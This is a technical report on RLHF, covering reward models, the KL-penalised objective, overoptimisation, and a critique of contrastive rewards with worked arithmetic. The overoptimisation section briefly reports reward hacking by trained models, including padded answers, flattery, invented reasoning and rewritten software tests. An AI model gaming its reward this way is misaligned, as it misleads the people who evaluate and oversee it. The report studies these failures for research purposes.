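# Contrastive rewards, reward model ensembles and averaged reference policies in RLHF

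## How RLHF trains a model, and where the three changes enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then learns by trial and error to write answers that score highly with that network. The second network only approximates what people want, so if training optimizes its scores too far, the answers get worse while the scores keep rising.

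In 2023 and 2024 researchers proposed three changes meant to make RLHF more reliable. Contrastive rewards subtract from each score the score that the model's starting version would have received on the same prompt. A reward model ensemble scores answers with several networks instead of one. A model soup keeps the language model near the average of two starting versions. All three change the same short formula, and most of the argument about them is about what that formula determines.

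### From demonstrations to a reward model

RLHF starts with a pretrained language model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. People write example answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the model to imitate them. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produces the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account of the whole procedure, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning.

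Good example answers are expensive, and for qualities like tone or safety there is often no single right answer to copy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that comparing two answers is easier than writing an ideal one. Its running example is a prompt asking whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer reads "Jacob Zuma", and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The person comparing them preferred the second. Thousands of choices like this train the reward model, which is usually a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that produces a single number. We write r(x,y) for the score it gives response y to prompt x.

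The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where y_w is the response the person chose and y_l is the other one. All logarithms here are natural. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1 and 1.31 when it trails by 1.

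For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, so each of about 33,000 prompts yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a cross-validation test, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72% accuracy and those of other labellers with 70%. The next stage therefore trains the language model to raise a score that fails to match a labeller's choice on more than a quarter of pairs, although much of that mismatch must come from disagreement among the labellers.

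Only a difference of scores appears in the Bradley-Terry formula. Add any quantity f(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and it cancels:

(r(x,y₁) + f(x)) − (r(x,y₂) + f(x)) = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)

Scores of 2 and 1 for two responses to the same prompt fit the data as well as scores of 102 and 101. The offset can also differ between prompts, so a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another is not evidence that the first response is better for its prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. In practice, developers set the overall level by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted all scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. Shifting every score by the same constant does not remove the differences in offset between prompts.

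### The objective and its exact optimum

Reinforcement learning starts with two copies of the SFT model. One of them, the policy π, goes on learning. The other stays frozen as the reference model, π_ref. Training tries to make the following as large as possible, averaged over prompts:

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses that the policy produces, so it is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely give. The KL coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it learned from, and without a penalty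 the policy can end up giving only a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution, which is unusual in reinforcement learning:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we write r as β·log exp(r/β) and collect terms, the objective for a single prompt becomes β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy π, and the KL in the second is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* maximizes the objective.

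Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The reference model gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 2. With β = 1, the unnormalised weights are 0.8·e¹ = 2.17 for A and 0.2·e² = 1.48 for B. B's probability therefore rises from 20% to 1.48/3.65, or 40%. With β = 0.25, the exponents are 4 and 8, the weights are 43.7 and 596.2, and B's probability is 93%.

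| | Reference model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Probability of B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Mean reward | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.93 |
| KL from the reference model | 0 | 0.11 | 1.27 |

A one-point lead in score multiplies the odds of B over A by e at β = 1 and by e⁴, about 55, at β = 0.25. Errors in the score are amplified by the same factor. Suppose the reward model is wrong about B, and the true values are 1 for A and 0 for B. The true average reward is then 0.80 for the reference model, 0.60 for the policy at β = 1 and 0.07 for the policy at β = 0.25, even though the last has the highest measured reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the gap between training on a flawed reward and training on the true one grows as the reward error grows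 and as β shrinks.

### PPO and the critic

Real prompts have far too many possible responses to compute Z(x), so developers approach the optimum by sampling, usually with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). In each round, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores each one. The program then subtracts β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from the score, applying the penalty token by token. For example, a response with a score of 2 and a log-ratio of 5 has a penalised reward of 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5 when β is 0.1.

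Whether a reward of 1.5 is good depends on the prompt. PPO therefore trains another network alongside the policy, the critic (or value function), which predicts the reward to expect. If the critic predicted 1.1, the response did 0.4 better than expected, and the update makes its tokens more likely. If the critic predicted 1.9, the update makes them less likely. Ouyang and colleagues started their critic from the reward model's weights. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on an open-source training framework, also recommends this as a stable starting point. PPO also clips each update so that a response's probability can't move far from its value under the previous round's policy. Clipping limits how much the policy changes in each round, while the KL penalty discourages it from moving far from the SFT model over the whole of training.

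In practice, PPO doesn't seem to get very close to the exact optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest reward available at each level of KL on a safety task and a summarisation task. PPO fell well short of it on both, as did GRPO, a relative of PPO that drops the critic and compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt. Two tasks are limited evidence, but the result matters for the rest of this report because a change to the reward can help training in practice without moving the optimum.

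### Overoptimisation

Developers had often seen models get worse while their reward went up, but measuring the effect was harder because each measurement would need new human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and checked the gold score along the way.

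They applied the pressure in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training of the policy: draw n responses from the model, score them all with the proxy, keep the top one. Larger n means harder selection. There is a standard formula for how far this moves the output distribution from the original model:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

The formula above comes from ranking responses by score. Let u be the share of the original model's responses that a given response beats. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n·u^(n−1), and the formula is the average logarithm of that density under best-of-n. It gives 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. It grows slowly because each doubling of n adds at most log 2.

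*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the KL formula, which papers had used as an equality for years, is an upper bound. Its counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one good and one bad. Best-of-4 returns the good one 15 times in 16, so the true KL is 0.46, while the formula gives 0.64. The true KL can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, however large n becomes. The formula is close when each response is so improbable that the n draws contain no repeats, which is normal for paragraphs of text. The paper also shows that, as scored by the reward model, best-of-n has a win rate of at most n/(n+1) against a fresh draw from the original model, or 80% for n = 4.

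With both methods Gao and colleagues found the same shape. The gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. The falling stretch is overoptimisation. Writing d for the square root of the KL, they fitted the gold score, measured from the starting model's level, with

- best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model (their paper calls them α and β, but β here is the KL coefficient). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back at the starting model's level by d = a/b. This was more than curve-fitting after the fact: the researchers chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it out to n = 60,000, where it held. Larger proxies had smaller b and so declined later. More preference data helped too, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat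 chance whatever their size. Policy size mattered surprisingly little, with a 6-billion-parameter policy peaking at almost the same KL as a 1.2-billion one.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold score to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps adding length long after it stops helping. Random noise in the proxy is not enough to explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy equals the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, selecting responses by proxy score still raises the expected gold score, though by less than it would without the noise.

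Their result on the KL penalty raises doubts about standard practice. When they varied β, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty only made the policy stop sooner, as ending the run early would. They warned that this result could be sensitive to training settings, and they ran all their other PPO experiments without a penalty. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the set-up with open models and flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. With a single reward model, they needed β = 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, which significantly reduced final performance. The two findings are compatible, because a penalty that keeps the policy near the SFT model can prevent the gold score from falling, mainly by limiting how far the policy moves.

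The synthetic set-up has limits that its inventors acknowledge. The gold reward model is a network from the same family as the proxies, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble a person. The set-up also cannot capture mismatches between what labellers choose and what they want.

Reward hacking, meaning gains in proxy reward that come from exploiting the reward model's errors, persists in larger models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), documents padded answers, flattery of the user, invented reasoning and rewritten software tests, under rewards from human preferences, AI judges and automatic checkers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained heavily with reinforcement learning, hacked its reward substantially more often than its sibling DeepSeek-V3 on the tool-use tasks of *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026). In *Which Loopholes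 Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that small policies exploited AI judges only on hard prompts, and only after the researchers had seeded the exploits in earlier training. Much of this recent evidence concerns AI judges and automatic checkers, so it applies to rewards learned from human preferences only by analogy.

### Where each change acts on the objective

The formula again:

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

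Contrastive rewards are r(x,y) minus the mean score of the reference model's responses to the same prompt. The subtraction sets the zero point of r for each prompt, which preference data don't determine. In the two-response example, the reference model's mean score is 1.2, so A's reward falls from 1 to −0.2 and B's from 2 to 0.8.

With an ensemble, r comes from several reward models instead of one. Each model scores the same response, and a rule such as the mean or the minimum combines their scores. If one model mistakenly gives B a 2 and a second gives it a 0, while both give A a 1, B's combined score is 1 under the mean and 0 under the minimum. A's is 1 under both rules, so B loses its lead.

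A model soup keeps the reward unchanged and replaces π_ref in the penalty with a model whose weights are the average of two SFT models' weights. The scores are still 1 and 2, but the penalty now depends on how far the policy departs from the averaged model's split rather than the original 80/20 split.

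## Subtracting the reference model's reward: the method and its results

Preference data don't determine the zero point of the reward for each prompt. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set it to the SFT model's score on that prompt. Their method beat ordinary PPO on every task in their main comparisons, but many of the samples were small, and the theorem they offer as an explanation fails in a simple case.

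### The procedure

Before reinforcement learning starts, the SFT model writes k responses to each training prompt and the reward model scores them. The mean of those k scores is stored with the prompt and stays fixed. During training, the policy's reward is its own score minus the stored mean:

r_c(x,y) = r(x,y) − (1/k)·[r(x,y₁) + … + r(x,y_k)]

Here y₁ to y_k are the SFT model's responses, and r_c is the contrastive reward. The main experiments used k = 5. Almost all the extra computation happens before training, since the program only looks up one number per prompt during training.

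Subtraction makes the rewards smaller, which Shen and colleagues compare to lowering the learning rate. To undo this, they multiply the contrastive reward by a factor λ:

λ = running mean of r / running mean of r_c

A running mean is an average that the program updates during training. The table shows an easy prompt, on which the SFT model already scores well, and a hard one. To keep the arithmetic short, λ is computed from only these two responses.

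| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Five SFT scores | 4.1, 3.8, 4.4, 3.9, 3.8 | −1.2, −0.8, −1.5, −0.6, −0.9 |
| Their mean | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| Policy's score | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| Contrastive reward | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Contrastive reward × λ | 0.55 | 4.15 |

The raw scores average 2.35 and the contrastive rewards average 0.85, so λ is 2.35/0.85, or 2.76. The response to the easy prompt has a much higher raw score, but the response to the hard prompt has the larger contrastive reward because it improves much more on the SFT model. A response scoring 3.6 on the easy prompt would get a contrastive reward of −0.4, even though its raw score is well above any on the hard prompt.

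PPO then runs as usual, with the KL penalty (β = 0.05 in these experiments) subtracted from the rescaled reward. Multiplying by λ also changes the weight of the reward relative to that penalty, a side effect the next section examines.

### The five claimed benefits

Shen and colleagues claim that contrastive rewards penalise uncertain scores, make training more robust to reward-model errors, encourage the policy to improve on its starting point, adjust for the difficulty of each prompt, and reduce the variance of PPO's updates.

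The worked example directly shows the third and fourth effects. A response gets a positive reward only if it scores above the SFT model's average for that prompt, and the same raw score earns a higher reward on a harder prompt.

The variance claim also has a plausible basis. The mean rewards for the two prompts differ by five points before the policy has improved on either, and subtraction removes that difference. But PPO's critic is meant to remove it too. If the critic predicts 4.0 on the easy prompt and −1.0 on the hard one, ordinary PPO also credits the two responses with 0.2 and 1.5. Subtracting the stored mean therefore helps most when the critic's predictions are poor.

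*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical problems in reinforcement learning for language models, describes the critic as a second network about as large as the policy, which roughly doubles the memory needed. The critic's predictions also sometimes drift, which makes the policy's updates go wrong. Methods without a critic calculate their baseline from the current policy's own responses to the prompt. GRPO uses the mean reward of all the responses, while RLOO compares each response with the mean reward of the others, as the formulas in *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) show.

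These baselines change as the policy changes, whereas Shen and colleagues' baseline is fixed at the start of training. Suppose that late in training the policy writes four responses to the easy prompt, scoring 4, 5, 5 and 6. Under RLOO, the response scoring 4 gets 4 − 5.33 = −1.33, so the update makes it less likely. The contrastive rewards for the four responses are 0, 1, 1 and 2. None is negative, so PPO still needs its critic to identify which responses score below the policy's current average.

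### Testing the theorem

The claims about uncertainty and robustness need more support, and Shen and colleagues offer a theorem. In its simplified setting every response is either good (r* = 1) or bad (r* = 0), and the reward model gives it a score of 1 or 0. The reward model scores a good response 0 with probability c₁ and a bad response 1 with probability c₀. With r for the score of the policy's response and r_base for the score of a response from the SFT model, the theorem is:

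E[r] − E[r_base] = (1 − c₁ − c₀) · P(r_base ≠ r) · (2P(r* = 1) − 1)

The first factor shrinks as the reward model becomes less reliable. If the formula held in general, an unreliable reward model would give the policy a smaller contrastive reward, which is what penalising uncertainty means here.

Suppose the reward model never makes a mistake, and the policy and the SFT model each independently give a good response 60% of the time. Both average scores are 0.6, so the left side is 0. On the right, the first factor is 1. The two scores differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and the last factor is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. The right side is therefore 0.096.

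The proof in the appendix does contain an assumption that removes the conflict. Its wording is hard to follow, but the algebra requires the two scores to agree equally often whether the policy's response is good or bad. In the example they don't: a good response from the policy matches the SFT model's score 60% of the time, and a bad one matches it 40% of the time. To satisfy the assumption and still have the scores differ 48% of the time, the SFT model would have to give good responses with probability 0.6 × 0.52 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.504. The policy's lead would then be 0.6 − 0.504 = 0.096, as the formula predicts. (When the reward model does make mistakes, the proof also needs agreement to be independent of the policy's score once r* is known.)

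This is a strange assumption about a baseline. It requires the SFT model's success rate to be at least as close to 50% as the policy's, so a policy that succeeds more than half the time can never have a lower success rate than the SFT model. At the start of training the policy is the SFT model, so its expected lead must be zero, but the formula gives zero only in special cases, such as when the model succeeds exactly half the time or the two scores never differ.

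A direct calculation avoids the problem. Let p be the policy's chance of giving a good response and b the SFT model's, and suppose the reward model makes mistakes at the same rates on both. Then:

E[r] = c₀ + (1 − c₁ − c₀)·p

E[r] − E[r_base] = (1 − c₁ − c₀)·(p − b)

For example, suppose c₁ is 0.2 and c₀ is 0.1. If the policy succeeds 70% of the time and the SFT model 60%, their average scores are 0.59 and 0.52, so the contrastive reward averages 0.07. The true improvement is 0.10, so noise has removed 30% of it. The raw score also rises by only 0.07 when the success rate goes from 60% to 70%. Subtraction therefore removes the constant c₀ but not the 30% reduction caused by noise.

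Reward hacking violates the assumption of equal error rates. Suppose training leads the policy to a style of bad answer that the reward model accepts half the time, so c₀ is 0.5 for the policy and still 0.1 for the SFT model. Suppose also that the policy's true success rate falls to 50%. Its average score is now 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, against 0.52 for the SFT model, so the contrastive reward averages +0.13 even though the policy has become worse. The stored scores can't be used to detect this error because the SFT model rarely wrote that kind of answer.

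Correcting for noise requires an estimate of how often the reward is wrong. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) models errors in 0-or-1 rewards as random flips and adjusts the training signal for them. In the equal-rates example, dividing the contrastive reward of 0.07 by 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7 would recover the true improvement of 0.10.

### The comparisons with PPO

Shen and colleagues trained Llama 7B models on three sets of human preferences. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has 161,000 conversations judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI's summary dataset has pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. PKU's safety dataset has both preferences and safety labels, and they kept only the pairs in which the preferred answer was also marked safe. They compared their method with the SFT model, PPO, and DPO, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

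The most careful evaluation combined GPT-4 with people. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it preferred the same response both times, its verdict stood. Otherwise three annotators voted. On HH-RLHF with k = 5, the results against PPO were:

| | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 32.4% | 52.9% | 14.7% |
| Helpfulness | 48.0% | 22.5% | 29.5% |

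The adjusted win rate, which counts a tie as half a win, is about 59% on both tasks. Each estimate uses about 100 prompts, so the 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 52 to 65% for harmlessness and 51 to 68% for helpfulness. Contrastive rewards probably did better than PPO on these prompts, but the advantage could be negligible or large. When GPT-4 judged without human help, about 68% of the HH-RLHF comparisons were ties and the adjusted win rate was about 55% (interval roughly 50 to 60%).

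Even much larger samples leave a fair amount of uncertainty when many comparisons are ties. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports an HH-RLHF test in which 455 of 800 comparisons were ties. Its win rate among the other 345 was 68.4%, with a 95% interval from 63.3% to 73.1%. All these intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts. PPO runs with different random seeds can also produce different models, and Shen and colleagues' tables don't report the variation across repeated runs.

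Two public reward models also served as automatic judges: UltraRM-13B, which scores each response separately, and PairRM, which compares two responses. The samples were larger, with 500 prompts each for HH-RLHF and the PKU data and 200 for summaries. The table gives the share of comparisons that contrastive rewards won.

| | UltraRM, against PPO | PairRM, against PPO | PairRM, against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
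| HH-RLHF | 54.4% | 77.2% | 71.8% |
| Summaries | 74.0% | 75.5% | 71.3% |
| PKU safety | 51.8% | 76.3% | 72.0% |

The two judges give win rates of 54.4% and 77.2% for the same comparison on HH-RLHF. With 500 prompts, the margins of error are about 4 points, so chance can't explain the gap, and the judges are measuring different things. UltraRM's average scores on HH-RLHF were 6.325 for the SFT model, 8.204 for PPO and 8.248 for contrastive rewards. PPO accounts for nearly all the improvement over the SFT model, and subtracting the reference model's reward adds 0.044. The 54.4% win rate is only just distinguishable from 50%, and the 51.8% win rate on the PKU data is within the margin of error.

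PairRM's results are also odd because, on all three datasets, contrastive rewards beat PPO by more than they beat the SFT model, which had no reinforcement learning. If PairRM's preferences followed a Bradley-Terry model, these results would imply that PPO wins only about 43 to 45% of comparisons with the SFT model. So either PairRM is unreliable on these responses or the PPO baseline was weak in a way that UltraRM's results didn't show. The 77.2% figure is therefore either hard to trust or less impressive because the baseline was easy to beat.

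The PPO implementation that Shen and colleagues started from divides rewards by their running standard deviation. They found that the standard deviation kept growing, which steadily shrank the rewards and slowed learning, so they removed the division. They describe their baseline as the same implementation with a KL penalty, but don't make clear whether they removed the division there too. If they left it in, some of the reported gain comes from removing it from their own method.

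Some of the printed results are also inconsistent. The win rate for helpfulness against PPO is 58.0% in the main results but 48.0% in the experiment on k, for what should be the same comparison. The table above uses 48.0% because it adds up to 100% with the ties and losses printed beside it. For summaries, UltraRM's win rate against PPO is 74.0% in the main results and 80.0% in the experiment on k, although the average score is 6.824 in both. The preprint doesn't explain either mismatch.

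Summaries still provide the strongest evidence for the method. PPO raised the average UltraRM score from 6.387 to 6.651, and contrastive rewards raised it to 6.824. PairRM and UltraRm results roughly agree, and even 74.0% of 200 prompts is far above 50%. The new method also came out ahead when GPT-4 alone judged the summaries, with 39 wins, 12 losses and 49 ties.

### Two benchmarks with Mistral 7B

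Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the starting model. On MT-Bench, which grades answers to multi-turn questions out of 10, contrastive rewards scored 6.90, PPO 6.88, the starting model 6.83 and DPO 6.68. Each result is the average of two scores. Contrastive rewards led PPO on the first, 7.281 to 7.150, but trailed on the second, 6.525 to 6.612. The overall lead of 0.02 is no evidence of an improvement, since PPO did better on one of the two scores. Shen and colleagues also stress that their model beat Llama-2-70b-chat, which is ten times its size and scored 6.86, but their PPO baseline beat it too.

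RED-EVAL gave a much clearer result. This benchmark uses dangerous questions to measure a model's attack success rate, which is how often it gives a harmful answer. The questions appear on their own, with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, and inside a staged conversation.

| | Staged conversation | Step-by-step | Plain question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.970 | 0.206 | 0.241 | 0.472 |
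| DPO | 0.462 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.161 |
| PPO | 0.239 | 0.105 | 0.005 | 0.116 |
| Contrastive rewards | 0.101 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.043 |

The smallest non-zero rate, 0.005, suggests about 200 questions per format. If so, in the staged conversations the model trained with contrastive rewards gave harmful answers to about 20 questions, and the PPO model to about 48. That difference is more than three times its standard error, and so is the one for step-by-step prompts. Sampling error over questions is therefore unlikely to explain either difference, but comparing one model from each method can't separate the method's effect from random variation between training runs. A model can also lower its attack success rate by refusing more often in general. MT-Bench wouldn't detect much of that, because its questions are mostly harmless and few are borderline.

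None of these experiments directly tests robustness to reward-model errors. Unlike Coste and colleagues, Shen and colleagues added no label noise and compared only finished models. They chose each model because it had the highest reward on validation prompts, but that reward is the proxy, so the choice could favour an overoptimised model under either method. Their results can show that one final model was better than another, but not whether subtraction delayed the point at which quality starts to fall.

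### How many reference responses are needed?

If subtracting the stored mean improves training, a more accurate mean should improve it further. When the SFT model's scores on a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the stored mean is off by about 1 point with k = 1, 0.58 with k = 3 and 0.45 with k = 5. The error for each prompt stays the same throughout training because the program never redraws the k responses.

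Shen and colleagues conclude that more responses generally bring larger improvements. Their comparisons with PPO give it partial support:

| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, wins minus losses (points) | 15.7 | 11.7 | 17.7 |
| Helpfulness, wins minus losses (points) | 2.9 | 14.7 | 18.5 |
| HH-RLHF, UltraRM win rate | 49.2% | 52.4% | 54.4% |
| Summaries, UltraRM win rate | 74.0% | 81.0% | 80.0% |
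| PKU safety, UltraRM win rate | 51.4% | 51.4% | 51.8% |

Helpfulness improves with k and harmlessness shows no trend. The first two rows have margins of error of roughly 13 to 17 points, so even the rise from 2.9 to 18.5 could be chance. UltraRM's average score is highest at k = 3 on all three datasets. With a single reference response, contrastive rewards did slightly worse than PPO on HH-RLHF, averaging 7.973 against 8.204. One response may therefore be too few, and going from three to five made no clear difference.

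The table omits the human-assisted results for summaries because the printed figures are inconsistent. For k = 1 and k = 3, losses exceed wins but the margin is positive, and for k = 5 the percentages add up to 103. If wins and losses were swapped in the first two rows, the margins would be 3, 15 and 28 points, which fits the text's description of steady improvement.

Shen and colleagues also checked whether the method helps most on hard prompts. They split the prompts by the SFT model's average score and found that the reward rose more during training in the low-scoring group on all three datasets. This is consistent with the worked example, but other causes could produce the same pattern. Low-scoring prompts have more room for improvement, and some are in the low group only because the SFT model happened to write a few bad responses. New responses to those prompts would score higher on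 average even without training.

### Evidence from other researchers

No independent replication of the comparison between contrastive rewards and PPO seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which subtracts a reference reward and then passes the result through a sigmoid to keep it between 0 and 1. The paper cites Shen and colleagues but doesn't include plain subtraction among the seven rival methods it tests, so its results don't show how well subtraction works alone. It finds that a single reference response is enough for its version, whereas contrastive rewards gave weak results with k = 1 on HH-RLHF. The sigmoid may explain this difference by limiting the effect of a badly estimated mean.

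*Poolwise* (2026) tests subtraction in a different setting, selecting the best responses from a pool that covers many prompts, and finds that it does harm. Subtracting each prompt's reference mean doesn't change the order of responses within a prompt, but it changes which prompts the selected responses come from. If we could keep only one of the two responses in the earlier example, we would choose the one scoring 4.2 using raw scores, but the other, with a contrastive reward of 1.5, after subtraction.

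With raw scores, the selected responses had a mean helpfulness rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model. Random selection gave 2.83, and the best possible selection gave 3.73. Subtraction replaced 23% to 50% of the 454 selected responses. The replacements averaged 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for the responses they replaced. Subtraction shifted selections from the prompts with the best available answers towards those with the worst. The experiment also tested subtracting only a fraction of the mean, and the best fraction on development prompts was zero in nearly every case.

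So the level of a raw score can carry real information about quality across prompts, even though the preference data don't determine it. Subtraction removes that information, which counts against treating the adjustment for difficulty as an improvement in the scores themselves. The loss matters less for PPO, which doesn't choose between prompts. The policy has to answer every prompt in the batch, and each update changes which answers it is likely to give.

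## Why subtraction alone leaves the best policy unchanged

If PPO subtracts the same number from every score on a prompt, the differences between the scores stay the same, so exactly the same policy maximises the RLHF objective. This is the central objection to contrastive rewards. Any benefit must come from how training proceeds, or from something else that changed along with the subtraction.

### The offset cancels

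Write m(x) for the stored mean. With contrastive rewards, the optimal policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x)·exp((r(x,y) − m(x))/β) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)·exp(−m(x)/β)

The last factor is the same for every response to the prompt, so it multiplies Z(x) by the same amount and cancels when we divide by Z(x). In the two-response example, where the contrastive rewards are −0.2 and 0.8, the weights at β = 1 become 0.8·e^(−0.2) = 0.655 for A and 0.2·e^(0.8) = 0.445 for B. B's probability is 0.445/1.100, or 40%, as before.

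Subtraction lowers every policy's objective by the same amount, the average of m(x) over the prompts. If one policy beats another on raw scores, it therefore does so by the same margin on contrastive rewards, even if training doesn't reach the optimum. This is also true when the first policy does better on easy prompts and the second on hard ones, so adjusting for difficulty doesn't make the objective favour hard prompts.

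Subtraction also cannot correct for uncertainty. Suppose the reward model is erratic on some prompt and gives a bad response 3 and a good one 1. Subtracting the stored mean of 2 gives contrastive rewards of 1 and −1, so the bad response still scores two points higher. To penalise uncertainty, a method would have to narrow that gap or treat the two responses differently.

The same cancellation occurs in the updates. Policy-gradient methods move the model's parameters along the average of r(x,y)·∇log π(y|x), where ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that makes response y more probable. Subtraction adds −m(x) times the average of ∇log π(y|x), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1:

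Σ π(y|x)·∇log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

Han and Hu (2026) state in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that any baseline, a number subtracted from the reward, leaves the expected gradient unchanged if it is independent of the sampled response given the prompt. The stored mean meets this condition because it is computed from responses the SFT model wrote before training began.

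### An ablation that found no effect

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) tested subtraction alone as an ablation of their full method, which also applies a log-sigmoid function to the difference. They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO for 20,000 steps on Anthropic's helpfulness data, using a reward model with 220 million parameters. Subtraction alone didn't change performance relative to raw scores, which they explain by the subtracted term cancelling out of the optimal policy.

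Their reference value for helpfulness was the estimated 85th percentile of the SFT model's scores instead of the mean, but any value that depends only on the prompt cancels in the same way. Noise in the reference value is also unlikely to explain the null result, since they estimated the value from 64 responses per prompt, compared with five in the main experiments of Shen and colleagues. However, the ablation covers only one task and one small policy.

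Shen and colleagues, by contrast, report gains over PPO on every dataset. An important difference is that Wang and colleagues trained each version of the reward at several values of β, so they could compare versions at similar distances from the SFT model. Shen and colleagues used only β = 0.05, multiplied the contrastive reward by λ, and may have removed a reward-scaling step from their own method but not from the baseline.

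### What subtraction can change during training

Subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but it can reduce the noise in the sample-based estimates used for training. In the two-response example, suppose a single parameter controls the log-odds of B. At the start, sampling B moves the parameter by 0.8 times B's reward, and sampling A moves it by −0.2 times A's reward.

| | Sampled B (20%) | Sampled A (80%) | Average | Standard deviation |
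|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1.60 | −0.20 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Contrastive reward | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged, but raw scores would need nine times as many samples for the same precision. The critic already provides much of this benefit once it has learned to predict the scores. Suppose an untrained critic predicts 1.5 for both the easy and the hard prompt of the earlier example, where the SFT model averages 4 and −1. PPO then overestimates the advantage of every response to the easy prompt by 2.5 points and underestimates it by the same amount for the hard one. With contrastive rewards, the correct prediction at the start of training is about 0 for both prompts, which is easier to learn.

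Shen and colleagues started the critic from the reward model's weights, which weakens this explanation. The critic's initial predictions are probably fairly close to the expected raw score for each prompt. With contrastive rewards, those predictions are too high or too low by roughly the stored mean, and training has to correct them.

Clipping can also make subtraction matter. PPO updates the policy several times on the same batch, so it weights each response by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. With these weights, the average of ∇log π(y|x) stays at zero only if nothing limits the ratios. Han and Hu show that when an algorithm truncates or clips them, adding a constant to the reward changes the expected update.

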